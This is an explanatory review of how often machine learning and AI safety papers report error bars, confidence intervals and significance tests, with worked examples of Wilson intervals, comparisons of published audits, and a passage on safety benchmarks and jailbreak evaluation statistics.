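# How often AI safety papers report uncertainty, and what checklists require of them

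## What does it mean to report uncertainty, and how is its frequency counted?

Reporting uncertainty means stating, next to a measured result, how much that result could have varied. In machine learning the result is usually a score or a rate. A researcher gives a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to reply to prompts) hundreds of test prompts, counts the replies that are wrong, harmful or deceptive, and publishes the percentage. AI safety research relies heavily on such percentages because much of it measures how often a model does something its developers do not want. A second team using different prompts would get a somewhat different percentage. Researchers can indicate how different by reporting an error bar (a range around the result), the spread over repeated runs, or the result of a significance test.

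Several teams have counted how many published papers report uncertainty, and some large conferences now ask authors about it on a checklist. The counts differ a great deal. Much of the difference comes from what each team chose to count, so it helps to know what an error bar can cover before looking at the counts.

### Why a measured rate varies

Suppose a model gives a harmful reply to 12 of 100 prompts. That count depends partly on which prompts happened to be chosen. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in an evaluation as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of questions. The count also depends on chance in the replies. A language model normally picks each word partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal on one try and a harmful answer on the next.

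Miller separates the two in a formula for the variance of the overall score on n questions, (Var(x) + average σ²)/n, where x is a question's long-run average score and σ² is the variance of single replies to that question. Adding questions shrinks both terms, while asking each question several times shrinks only the σ² term. In Miller's example, with right-or-wrong scoring and difficulty spread evenly from 0 to 1, taking two replies per question cuts the total variance by a third, and no number of replies can cut it by more than two thirds.

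In studies that train a model, chance also enters through the seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices. A new seed can change the model's starting weights and the order of its training data, which produces a slightly different model. Researchers can ignore this variation when testing a finished commercial model, but not when claiming that a training method makes models safer.

The wording of a question also affects a model's replies, and researchers can measure this effect separately from chance variation. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) describes one way to do this. Researchers ask the model a question under 10 random seeds with the wording fixed, then under 30 rewordings with random sampling turned off, and compute the spread of each set of replies.

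The choice of judge also adds uncertainty. Reading thousands of replies by hand is slow, so researchers often use another language model to decide which ones count as harmful. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) had three judge models score 141 replies to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark (a fixed set of test prompts with a scoring rule). Differences in the judges' strictness accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, and their disagreements over particular replies for another 16.7%. Prompt wording alone contributed less than 0.5%, though wording and judge in combination added 12.4%. The replies came from only 36 prompts, so the exact shares may not carry over to other benchmarks. The judge's influence also depends on the task. In *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026), the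 choice of judge explained about 44% of score variance for summaries and under 1% for translations.

An error bar covers only the things that the researchers let vary.

| The bar shows the spread across… | It captures | It misses |
|---|---|---|
| different prompts, one reply each | choice of prompts, chance in replies | training seed, wording, judge |
| reruns of the same prompts | chance in replies | choice of prompts, training seed, wording, judge |
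| models trained with different seeds, same prompts | chance in training and replies | choice of prompts, wording, judge |
| rewordings of the same prompts | wording, and usually chance in replies | choice of prompts, training seed, judge |
| judges scoring the same replies | choice of judge | everything else |

This is easy to overlook when the error bar is small. *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026) repeated its text generation with five seeds on a tenth of its benchmark and found standard deviations of only 0.012 to 0.044. But changing the judge reversed the order of two models. More data does not help with this either. In a simulation on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' replies, Messing computed 95% intervals from one judge and one wording. With 2,000 matches, those intervals contained the target value, an average over all the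 judges and wordings, only 78% of the time, because the extra matches had narrowed them around the result from one judge and one wording.

Error bars that cover only reruns are common on leaderboards for AI agents, and Messing advises reading them as lower bounds. Whether it matters that they leave out the choice of questions depends on the claim. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) model benchmark results with this in mind in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US standards institute NIST. NIST's announcement of that work, *New Report*, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on exactly these questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. The choice of questions is not a source of error for benchmark accuracy, so two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy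 but not in generalized accuracy. Most safety claims are of the general kind, since the particular prompts in a test are rarely of interest in themselves.

### What the numbers after the ± mean

The standard deviation describes how far single measurements spread around their mean. The standard error describes how far an estimate, such as a mean or a percentage, would move if someone repeated the study. For n independent measurements the standard error of the mean is the standard deviation divided by √n, so it shrinks as the study grows, while the standard deviation settles at some value and stays there. When the estimate is a proportion p, the formula becomes

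SE = √( p(1 − p) / n ).

For 12 harmful replies in 100 that gives √(0.12 × 0.88 / 100), or about 3.2 percentage points.

The sample size, n, has to count independent measurements. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026) gives the example of a simulation that tracks a million data packets in a single run, which counts as one measurement rather than a million. Collecting ten replies to each of 100 prompts raises a milder form of the same problem, and clustered standard errors are one remedy.

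A 95% confidence interval is a range produced by a method whose ranges would contain the true value in 95% of repeated studies. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, stress that the 95% describes the method over many uses, not any single interval, and holds only if the method's assumptions do. The textbook interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don’t Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that this formula fails on evaluations with fewer than a few hundred data points. For example, if a model misbehaves on 0 of 100 prompts, the formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies that 100 prompts are enough to rule out misbehavior. The Wilson interval avoids this by including every true rate that would put the observed result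 within 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error computed at that rate. For 0 of 100, it runs from 0% to about 3.7%.

A significance test produces a p-value, which is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real difference and every other assumption held. Researchers conventionally call a result significant when p is below 0.05.

Papers often print "±2" without saying whether it is a standard deviation, a standard error or a 95% interval. If the number comes from five seeds, the 95% interval for the mean is about ±2.5 if the 2 is a standard deviation, about ±5.6 if it is a standard error, and ±2 if it is already a 95% interval. The first two figures use the wider multiplier that so few runs require. *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) reproduces the checklist guidelines of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference,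 which ask authors to make clear whether an error bar is a standard deviation or a standard error. Papers in other fields also leave this out. *Poor statistical reporting, inadequate data presentation and spin persist despite editorial advice* describes an audit of papers published in 2015 in the *Journal of Neurophysiology*, which found that about 13% of those with error bars did not define them.

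### Twelve against twenty

Model A misbehaves on 12 of 100 prompts, and model B on 20 of 100 different prompts. A reader who sees only "12%" and "20%" will probably conclude that B misbehaves two thirds more often than A and is less safe to deploy.

The 95% Wilson intervals are about 7.0% to 19.8% for A and 13.3% to 28.9% for B. Comparing the models requires the uncertainty of the difference. With separate prompts the variances add, so the standard error of the 8-point gap is √(3.2² + 4.0²), about 5.2 points, and the 95% interval for the gap runs from about −2 to 18 points. B could therefore be far worse than A or slightly better. The usual test gives a p-value of about 0.12, meaning that two models with identical true rates would show a gap at least this large in about one comparison in eight.

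It would be just as wrong to conclude that the models are equally safe, because the study was too small to tell. Greenland and colleagues list this conclusion among the standard misreadings of p-values. A p-value above 0.05 leaves "no difference" as one of many possibilities, and here a gap of 15 points is another.

A reader also can't settle the matter by checking whether the two separate intervals overlap. If B had misbehaved on 24 prompts, its interval would have run from about 16.7% to 33.2% and still overlapped A's, but the interval for the difference would have been roughly 1.5 to 22.5 points, which excludes zero. In *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026) reviewed 55 studies of how researchers, students and professionals read statistics, and one of the errors they found was judging a difference by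 whether the intervals overlap.

Giving both models the same 100 prompts would have made the comparison more precise without any extra testing, because models tend to fail on the same prompts and some of the chance variation cancels. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) puts the correlation between leading models' question scores on popular evaluations at 0.3 to 0.7. At a correlation of 0.5, the same rates of 12% and 20% would give a standard error of about 3.7 points and an interval from roughly 1 to 15 points. At 0.3, the interval would still just include zero. To calculate the interval, a reader therefore needs both percentages, both sample sizes, whether the models shared their prompts, and, if they did, how closely their failures matched.

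### How an audit works

An audit is a study that reads a defined set of papers and counts how many report a given item. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) selected its papers in several steps before counting. It began with 46,114 articles from six conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search of titles and abstracts for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model" left 2,189. A language model screened those down to 522, and 29 expert reviewers cut them to the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. The paper's figure of 16.0% for uncertainty estimates or statistical tests therefore applies to benchmark papers, not to machine learning as a whole.

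The denominator can also differ in less obvious ways. Theory papers have no experimental results to put error bars on. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) collected 56,800 conference papers and excluded the 8% that were not empirical before computing any percentages. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) counted safety benchmarks instead of papers, and reviewed 210 of them. Sometimes the denominator includes only papers that report some uncertainty. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (2025) found that, among image-classification papers at MICCAI 2023, a medical imaging conference, 12% of those that reported any uncertainty gave confidence intervals. More than half of the classification papers reported no uncertainty, so the share of all classification papers with confidence intervals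 must be below 6%.

A person or a program then has to code each paper. A keyword search for "confidence interval" or "±" is fast, but it picks up papers that only discuss intervals and misses error bars that appear only in a plot. Human readers avoid both errors but are slow. Coakley and colleagues used a language model to look for shared code, open data and similar items, tuning its instructions on 400 papers that earlier researchers had coded by hand. Because the model received the text of each paper without the figures, the same setup would undercount error bars.

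Human readers also disagree. Auditors measure this by having two people code the same papers and computing kappa, which is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by one minus the chance agreement. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0. Bean and colleagues had a random 46 papers read twice and got an average kappa of .524 across 30 questions. With their version of kappa, that value would mean the readers agreed on about 76% of papers for a yes-or-no question. This is middling, and a gap of a few percentage points between two audits could easily come from differences between readers. Audits that sample papers also have sampling error. For example, a count of 30 in a random sample of 100 papers gives a 95% Wilson interval of about 22% to 40%.

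The largest differences between counts probably come from the rule for what qualifies as reporting. A loose rule accepts any spread, interval or test anywhere in the paper, while a strict rule requires an interval on the main claim and a statement of how it was calculated.

| Paper | What it contains | Loose | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A proof, no experiments | no | no |
| 2 | Attack success rates, no spread | no | no |
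| 3 | A new benchmark, single scores | no | no |
| 4 | A new benchmark, single scores | no | no |
| 5 | Bare main result; standard deviation over three seeds in an appendix | yes | no |
| 6 | Unexplained error bars in the main figure | yes | no |
| 7 | Standard deviation over five seeds on the main result | yes | no |
| 8 | Significance test on the main comparison, no interval | yes | no |
| 9 | A new benchmark, 95% interval on the main score, no method given | yes | no |
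| 10 | 95% Wilson interval on the main rate, method stated | yes | yes |

The loose rule counts 60% of the ten papers as reporting uncertainty, and the strict rule counts 10%. Among the nine papers with experiments, the rates are 67% and 11%, and among the three benchmark papers they are 33% and 0%. A coder that cannot see figures would miss paper 6, which would lower the loose rule's overall rate to 50%. Each rule has a flaw. The strict rule excludes paper 7, even though readers could calculate an interval from the standard deviation and number of seeds it reports. The loose rule fully counts paper 5 because of a number unrelated to its main result.

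Real papers are much like the invented ones. *Confidence intervals uncovered* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2024) examined all 221 papers at MICCAI 2023 on segmentation, the task of outlining organs or tumors in an image. Two researchers screened each paper independently, and three others resolved their disagreements. Of the 221 papers, 45.2% reported some form of variability and 21% reported a standard deviation, mostly without explaining how it was computed. One paper (0.5%) reported a confidence interval.

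## How often do machine learning papers report error bars, intervals or tests?

In nearly every count, most machine learning papers reported no error bars, intervals or statistical tests. The share that reported at least one ranges from 3% to 65%. The main recent figure is 16.0%, which Bean and colleagues published in November 2025 for papers introducing a language model benchmark. Most of the other counts cover papers from 2020 or earlier and are now out of date.

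### Conference papers from 2013 to 2020

An early audit of AI papers did not check for error bars, intervals or tests. In *State of the Art*, Gundersen and Kjensmo (2018) read 400 papers from two general AI conferences, IJCAI (2013 and 2016) and AAAI (2014 and 2016). They checked the 325 empirical papers for 16 items that would help another team repeat the work, such as shared data, source code and hardware specifications. They found that papers documented about a quarter of the items, but this result doesn't show how often papers reported uncertainty. *State of the Art* does recommend a significance test with a threshold of 0.005 for claims of new discoveries. A related item in the audit was whether papers stated which hypotheses they tested, and Gundersen notes in a later essay for the OECD that only 5% did.

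In *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance*, Bajgar, Kadlec and Kleindienst (2018) searched the 194 papers of ICLR 2017, a deep learning conference, for terms related to uncertainty reporting. Eleven papers (5.7%) contained at least one of nine terms connected with hypothesis tests, including "p-value", "t-test" and "ANOVA". A separate search for "confidence interval" also found 11 papers. Depending on how far the two groups overlap, between 5.7% and 11.3% of the papers contained any of these terms. Few of the others were pure theory, since 174 of the 194 had "experiment" in a heading.

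This keyword search is open to the usual errors, and it would also miss a paper that reports a mean and standard deviation over five seeds without using any of the search terms. Bajgar and colleagues call their survey rough, and they supported it with a closer look at papers on two reading-comprehension datasets. None of the more than ten papers presenting models for the Children's Book Test used a statistical test or a confidence interval, nor did any of the four ICLR 2017 papers on SQuAD.

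Most of the Children's Book Test papers gave only the score of the researchers' best model, without saying how many models they had trained. This makes scores hard to compare, because the best score tends to improve as the number of runs grows. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of five runs is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of ten is 1.54 above it. A team that trains ten models can therefore expect a best score almost 0.4 standard deviations higher than a team that trains five using the same method. The advantage shrinks if the team chooses its best model on one set of data and reports the score on another, because the two scores are not perfectly correlated.

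For *NIPS - Not Even Wrong?*, Király, Mateen and Sonabend (2018) started from the 679 abstracts of NeurIPS 2017 (then called NIPS). They selected papers that proposed a new supervised learning method for tabular data. In supervised learning, a program learns from labeled examples to predict the labels of new ones. Two of the three reviewers read each paper, and the third stepped in when they disagreed. The reviewers agreed on how to code 121 papers. Of these, 39 (32%) gave confidence intervals for performance. Only 4 of 120 (3%) formally compared the new method with an alternative, for example with a significance test.

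None of the 39 papers with confidence intervals explained how they calculated them or cited a source for the method. The 32% is therefore hard to interpret, because some of these papers may have shown only a standard deviation over runs. That would also help explain why the share is more than five times as high as at ICLR in the same year, since a human reader might accept an unexplained "±" as a confidence interval, but a search for "confidence interval" would miss it.

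The reviewers agreed fairly well on which papers had confidence intervals, with kappas between 0.61 and 0.72 across the three pairs. For formal comparisons, kappa was 0.67 and 0.79 for two pairs but only 0.19 for the third. A few disagreements can lower kappa sharply when almost every paper gets the same code.

A survey of authors gives a more favorable impression. Bouthillier and Varoquaux (2020), in *Survey of machine-learning experimental methods at NeurIPS2019 and ICLR2020*, questioned people with papers at those two conferences. They report response rates of 35.6% for NeurIPS authors and 48.6% for ICLR authors. Studies typically reported four results per model and task to measure variance, and about half used a different random seed for each experiment.

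These answers are self-reported, and authors who take care over their experiments may have been more willing to reply. Four results is also a small sample. If two models have four runs each and the same spread, the difference between them is significant in a t-test only when their averages are at least about 1.7 standard deviations apart. Bouthillier and Varoquaux also make the general point that small numbers of results limit statistical power, and they attribute the small numbers mostly to the cost of training modern models.

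### Machine translation, year by year

Marie, Fujita and Rubino (2021), in *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research*, applied one rule to machine translation papers from 2010 to 2020 to see whether significance testing changed over time. They searched the main computational linguistics conferences for titles containing "MT" or "translation" and kept the 769 papers that compared at least two translation systems, between 40 and 115 per year. They counted a paper as testing significance if it ran any significance test on a difference between automatic scores, even if it tested only one of its comparisons.

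The share of papers that reported a test peaked at 65.0% in 2011 and dropped sharply from 2016, after which the large majority reported none. The peak is uncertain because it is based on 26 of only 40 papers, which gives a 95% interval of about 50% to 78%. The later, low figures are based on many more papers, including 312 from 2018 to 2020, so chance is unlikely to explain the drop.

At about the same time, more researchers began copying a competing system's score from an earlier paper instead of running the system themselves. This was rare before 2015, but nearly 40% of papers did it in 2019 and 2020. The two usual tests in machine translation repeatedly resample or swap the sentences produced by the two systems being compared. Researchers can't run these tests with only a copied score, so copying may account for part of the decline in testing.

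Researchers who ran no test mostly judged a difference by its size. Marie and colleagues show why this is risky, using BLEU, a score based on how much a translation overlaps with a reference translation. They took the output of a Japanese-to-English system and replaced one sentence with a single token repeated 10,000 times, which lowered the BLEU score from 25.5 to 18.7. In most translation papers, even a gap of just over one point would count as strong evidence that one system is better. But the test found no significant difference here, because the whole gap came from one sentence.

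A significance test can account for the choice of sentences but not the choice of score. In the same competition, a rival system scored 26.6 on BLEU, significantly better than the original 25.5. The two systems did not differ significantly on chrF, another automatic score that tracks human judgments more closely.

### Benchmark papers

The more recent audits cover benchmarks. In *BetterBench*, Reuel, Hardy and colleagues (2024) chose 24 benchmarks, giving priority to those in common use, and rated them against 46 criteria. Sixteen were for foundation models, which are large models that people adapt to many tasks. At least two researchers rated each benchmark and then agreed on a score of 0, 5, 10 or 15 for each criterion. They consulted official websites and code repositories as well as papers.

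For 14 of the 24 benchmarks, the developers neither evaluated the same model more than once nor reported any significance or uncertainty. The 24 benchmarks scored an average of 5.62 out of 15 for reporting statistical significance. If those 14 all scored zero, the other ten averaged about 13.5, which would mean that developers tended to report significance either thoroughly or not at all.

The review by Bean and colleagues, with its 445 papers and 29 reviewers, is much larger. The papers come from three machine learning conferences (ICML, ICLR and NeurIPS, 2018 to 2024) and three language processing conferences (ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, 2020 to 2024). GPT-4o mini, the small language model that screened the 2,189 keyword matches, removed papers in three steps:

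- 1,251 that did not create a benchmark
- 92 that dealt mainly with other kinds of data, such as audio or video
- 324 whose main contribution was something other than the benchmark

The team checked the automated screening against 50 papers sorted by hand. The model kept eight of the nine papers that belonged in the review and wrongly kept two others. If it missed one in nine overall, the review left out roughly 55 eligible papers. Their omission would change the 16% figure only if those papers handled uncertainty differently from the rest.

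Reviewers answered an open question about the statistical methods each paper used to aggregate and compare its results. A second reviewer sorted the answers into categories, and the first reviewer checked the sorting. The rule was fairly loose, since the question gives "mean and variance" as an example of an answer, and a paper that printed a variance next to its average probably qualified. At one point the review describes the 16.0% as the share of papers that "conducted any statistical testing". That is narrower than the definition in its results and would exclude a paper with error bars but no test.

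Sixteen percent of 445 papers is about 71, and the 95% Wilson interval is about 13% to 20%. This interval treats the 445 as a sample from a wider population of similar benchmark papers. As a description of the papers at those six conferences, the count has no sampling error, because the team tried to include every eligible paper, but it could still be wrong because of mistakes in screening and reading.

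The size of the reading errors is hard to estimate. The mean kappa is 0.524, but values for single questions range from 0.07 (whether the paper defines what it measures) to 0.95 (which data splits it provides), and the published agreement figures omit the question about statistics. As a hypothetical example, if reviewers overlooked a quarter of the papers that reported uncertainty and made no other mistakes, the true share would be about 21%. If they found all of those papers but wrongly counted one in twenty of the others, it would be about 12%. Errors of this size would matter about as much as sampling error.

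Readers of the remaining 84% can still estimate some of the uncertainty themselves. In 81.3% of cases, the benchmark papers used exact match for at least some of their scoring, which marks each answer right or wrong. A reader can work out a rough standard error for such scores from the score and the number of questions alone. The reader can't recover the variation between runs, or the extra precision that comes from giving two models the same questions.

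### Which counts can be compared

The intervals below are 95% Wilson intervals that treat each set of papers or benchmarks as a random sample of similar ones.

| Audit | What the team examined | What qualified | Share | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gundersen and Kjensmo | 325 empirical papers, IJCAI and AAAI, 2013–2016 | nothing on uncertainty among the 16 items | none | none |
| Bajgar and colleagues | 194 papers, ICLR 2017 | a term connected with hypothesis tests | 5.7% | 3–10% |
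| Bajgar and colleagues | same papers | the phrase "confidence interval" | 5.7% | 3–10% |
| Király and colleagues | 121 papers on supervised learning, NeurIPS 2017 | confidence intervals, explained or not | 32% | 25–41% |
| Király and colleagues | 120 of the same papers | a formal comparison, such as a test | 3% | 1–8% |
| Bouthillier and Varoquaux | replies from authors, NeurIPS 2019 and ICLR 2020 | authors' own account of their experiments | typically 4 results per model and task | none |
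| Marie and colleagues | 769 machine translation papers, 2010–2020 | a test on at least one difference in scores | 65% in the peak year, 2011 | 50–78% |
| Reuel and colleagues | 24 benchmarks, mostly well known | repeated runs, or any report of significance or uncertainty | 42% | 24–61% |
| Bean and colleagues | 445 benchmark papers, up to 2024 | an uncertainty estimate or test used to compare results | 16% | 13–20% |

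Tests were rare in both counts for 2017. About 6% of the ICLR papers contained a testing term and 3% of the NeurIPS papers made a formal comparison, a difference so small that it could easily be chance. The gap for confidence intervals, between 6% and 32%, is too wide to be chance and is most likely due to the coding rules.

The two benchmark audits also differ, at 42% and 16%, by more than chance would explain. Reuel and colleagues, who found the higher share, gave credit for repeated runs and looked for evidence outside the paper. They also favored well-known benchmarks, whose developers may have been more careful than most. Any of these choices could have raised the share, but the published figures don't show how much each contributed. For a typical benchmark paper, 16% is the better estimate because it comes from a systematic search.

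The machine translation figures don't transfer to other fields. Translation researchers had two established tests and ready-made software for both, which may be why testing was once much more common there than at the general machine learning conferences.

All of these numbers measure whether papers contain an interval or a test, not whether the researchers calculated it correctly. Király and colleagues deliberately excluded correctness to keep their standard low. Auditors who have checked the numbers in machine learning papers have found many errors. *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* (2026) describes an earlier audit by the same team of 49 papers on programs that predict where software will have faults. Twenty-two of the papers (45%) contained demonstrable errors, and many others reported too little for the auditors to tell.

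### Is reporting becoming more or less common?

The 2017 figures in the table and the 16% from a sample that runs to 2024 are not evidence of a trend, because the two audits used different rules and covered different kinds of papers. Reporting would appear to have halved from 32% of papers, or to have risen fivefold from 3% if the starting point is the share of papers with a formal comparison. Researchers who propose a new prediction method often train it several times or on several splits of the data, which produces a spread of results, whereas those with a new benchmark may run each finished model on it only once.

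In 2018, Király and colleagues compared their results with Demšar's earlier review of ICML papers from 1999 to 2003 and argued that practice had probably deteriorated. Between 19% and 48% of the older papers had confidence intervals or something similar, so their 32% falls in the middle. Their case depends on formal comparisons, which appeared in up to 53% of the older papers and only 3% of the papers they reviewed. But Demšar also counted several simpler methods of comparing models, as they acknowledge. The older share was between 4% and 16% if only t-tests are counted. The interval around their 3% reaches 8%, so even this decline may be small or absent.

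The drop in machine translation is much better evidence, because the rule and the group of conferences stayed the same for eleven years. But it covers only one field up to 2020, so it can't show what happened in machine learning as a whole, where tests were already rare in 2017.

Bean and colleagues give one figure, 16%, for all years, so their review does not show a trend either. Only 14 of the 2,189 papers from their keyword search date from 2018 and 2019, and the number of papers in the final set grew every year. The 16% therefore mostly describes the later years.

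Because the field has grown so much, a trend in the share of papers with error bars would need careful interpretation even if the share were measured the same way every year. Coakley and colleagues, who studied shared code, data and other documentation, counted 1,206 papers at five leading AI conferences in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024. If much of that growth came in areas where error bars are unusual, the overall share would fall even if no researcher changed their habits.

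None of the audits in the table includes papers from 2025 or 2026. Audits tend to lag behind the work they describe. For example, the audit of software defect prediction appeared in January 2026 and covers experiments from 2019 to 2023. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) reviewed 373 studies of language model evaluation and safety, with searches running into mid-2026, but it still cites the 16% figure from Bean and colleagues for statistical practice in benchmark papers.

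## How often do AI safety papers report uncertainty?

No audit seems to have counted how many AI safety papers report error bars, intervals or statistical tests. The closest evidence is a review of 210 safety benchmarks. There are also two small audits, covering 18 alignment papers in total, and a preliminary review of nine documents from AI developers. This evidence suggests that safety researchers usually mention uncertainty but less often measure it.

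### The review of 210 safety benchmarks

Yu and colleagues' review, first released in January 2026 and since revised, found that 198 of the 210 benchmarks (94%) acknowledge uncertainty. This figure isn't comparable with the 16% that Bean and colleagues found for language model benchmarks, because the two teams counted different things. Yu and colleagues counted a benchmark if its developers named a source of uncertainty or variation, such as randomness in the model's replies, the choice of prompts or disagreement between judges. A sentence in a limitations section would meet this definition, and they note that most of the acknowledgments are disclaimers.

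The review does not report what share of benchmarks include an interval or repeated runs. Its appendix describes a check for confidence intervals and similar measures, but its results table has only one column on uncertainty, which uses the broad definition. StrongREJECT, a benchmark that Yu and colleagues cite for its 95% intervals, gets the same tick in that column as a benchmark with only a disclaimer.

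Their general remarks don't settle the question either. They write that benchmarks "typically report point estimates without confidence intervals", but also that many report variance, such as a mean toxicity score with its standard deviation. Both can be true, since a standard deviation is not a confidence interval. Under a loose coding rule, a large share of the 210 might therefore count as reporting uncertainty, and under a strict one only a few.

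Yu and colleagues also report that 166 benchmarks (79%) use a proportion of yes-or-no outcomes, such as the share of prompts the model refused, as their main or only measure. As with exact-match scores, readers can roughly estimate the sampling error if they know the number of prompts. A fixed set of data is used in 186 benchmarks (89%). Yu and colleagues point out that scores on fixed data still vary with the random seed, the phrasing of the prompts and the version of the judge, so a small improvement may be noise.

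The percentages are approximate, and Yu and colleagues advise reading the exact counts as indicative. They searched conference proceedings and preprints for safety-related words together with "benchmark", then coded the results in batches until no new practices appeared, which happened after about 160 benchmarks. They continued to 210 as a check. Qualitative researchers use this method to find the range of practices in a field, but it doesn't produce a random sample, so a confidence interval around the 94% would have no clear meaning. One person coded each benchmark and another reviewed the codes, but they report no kappa.

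Their definition of safety is also broad. The 210 entries include many benchmarks for social bias, privacy and image recognition, as well as tests of whether language models comply with harmful requests. One entry is a paper on children's rights and data, and the name UNQOVER appears twice. A few odd entries hardly affect the 94% figure, but the broad definition means it covers much more than behavioral safety studies, which measure how often a model does something unwanted.

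The review also includes its own small benchmark of how chatbots respond to teenagers with mental health problems. Yu and colleagues ran it three times and reported the averages without any measure of spread. They also report that their automated judge agreed exactly with an expert on 77% of 30 replies, but they omit the 95% Wilson interval, which is about 59% to 88%. Some sensitivity analyses are in the project's online repository, so an auditor's verdict on this paper would depend on whether they checked repositories.

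### Acknowledging uncertainty without measuring it

Readers can't tell from a disclaimer how much a result could vary. Suppose two teams each report that a model gave harmful replies to 2% of prompts, and both warn that other prompts might give a different rate. If the first team used 50 prompts, its 95% Wilson interval is about 0.4% to 10.5%, and if the second used 5,000, its interval is about 1.6% to 2.4%. Both papers carry the same warning, but the first result is compatible with a rate five times the one reported.

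Benchmark developers measure some kinds of uncertainty. Yu and colleagues found that most practical efforts concern the reliability of judges and human annotators. For example, developers let several judges vote or report how often annotators agree. AIR-Bench 2024, a benchmark built from government regulations and company policies, compared its automated judge with human ratings and reported a kappa of 0.86, but it gave refusal rates without intervals. The kappa is useful evidence about the judge, but it doesn't help a reader estimate how much a model's refusal rate would change with other prompts.

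Some developers omit error bars deliberately. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) measures how well AI systems withstand jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Its developers publish the measured error rates of their automated judge, which are still above their target. They argue that any margin of error they could report now would cover sampling variation but not the judge's mistakes. They are also withholding each system's results for particular hazards and types of attack until they can add margins of error. Their concern is reasonable, because Messing found that intervals based on a single judge can be much too narrow. Still, a margin labeled as covering only sampling would have shown readers the minimum uncertainty in the results.

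Omitting a numerical estimate of uncertainty matters most when the measured rate is close to zero, as it often is for the most serious harms. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the example of AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests. If a model produces no harmful replies, the one-sided 95% upper bound on its true rate of harmful replies is 0.57%. A model with a true rate of 0.1% would produce none 59.4% of the time. If a developer reports only that the test found no harmful replies, readers have to calculate this uncertainty themselves.

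These calculations assume that the prompts are independent. Benchmark developers often write many prompts from the same template, and a model that refuses one of them will probably refuse the others. Kaur uses a standard correction that divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between replies to prompts from the same template. With ten prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, AdvBench's 520 prompts would carry about as much information as 274 independent ones. Readers can make this correction only if the paper reports the number of templates and an estimate of the correlation.

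### Two small audits of alignment papers

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, reports two audits of papers on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act in line with human values. The first is a pilot for a larger study. Navaie alone coded ten papers:

- four on training models with human feedback
- three on safety evaluation and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke bad behavior
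- two on mechanistic interpretability, the study of how models work internally
- one on robustness to unusual or hostile inputs

Nine of the ten papers (90%, 95% interval 59.6% to 98.2%) contained an explicit statement of remaining risk or uncertainty. One paper (10%, 95% interval 1.8% to 40.4%) met the standard for complete reporting. None cited an independent check of its central claim.

The 90% figure is close to the 94% for benchmarks and has the same weakness. A paper counted toward the 90% if it had a substantive discussion of limitations, which Navaie calls a deliberately low bar. The pilot has no separate item for error bars.

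For the second audit, Navaie scored eight influential papers on eight principles, giving 0, 1 or 2 points for each. The papers include OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 and Anthropic's paper on Constitutional AI, which trains a model with written principles. For uncertainty accounting, the average was 0.00 in all four research areas, so every paper must have scored zero. To get two points, a paper needed a structured list of assumptions, unknowns and possible failures, a statement of the remaining risk and, where applicable, a calibration or sensitivity analysis. An unstructured discussion that went beyond generic limitations earned one point. The criteria don't include error bars, so a paper could have them and still score zero.

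A second person scored three of the eight papers. The two coders agreed on 83% of the 24 scores. Their weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.79. But only three of the 24 scores concerned uncertainty accounting, too few to show whether other readers would apply that criterion the same way.

Samples this small can rule out extremes, but they can't show whether a practice is uncommon or fairly widespread. None of the ten pilot papers has an independent check, so if they are roughly a random sample, it is unlikely that more than about 28% of alignment papers have one. If Navaie had looked for intervals on the main result and found them in two of the ten papers, the estimate would have ranged from about 6% to 51%. Navaie chose the eight papers in the second audit to cover different kinds of research, so they are not a random sample. The newest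 is from 2023.

The larger study was still in progress when Navaie published these results in July 2026. Under the registered plan, two people will code at least 30 randomly chosen papers on the same five items as the pilot. The larger sample will narrow the intervals, but a practice found in 5 of 30 papers would still have an interval of about 7% to 34%. Unless Navaie adds an item for error bars, the study also won't show how many alignment papers have them.

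### Jailbreak and red-teaming studies

Researchers who test jailbreaks usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that get a model to produce something it should refuse. Nobody appears to have audited how many of these papers give uncertainty intervals. Critics have focused on whether the rates are comparable.

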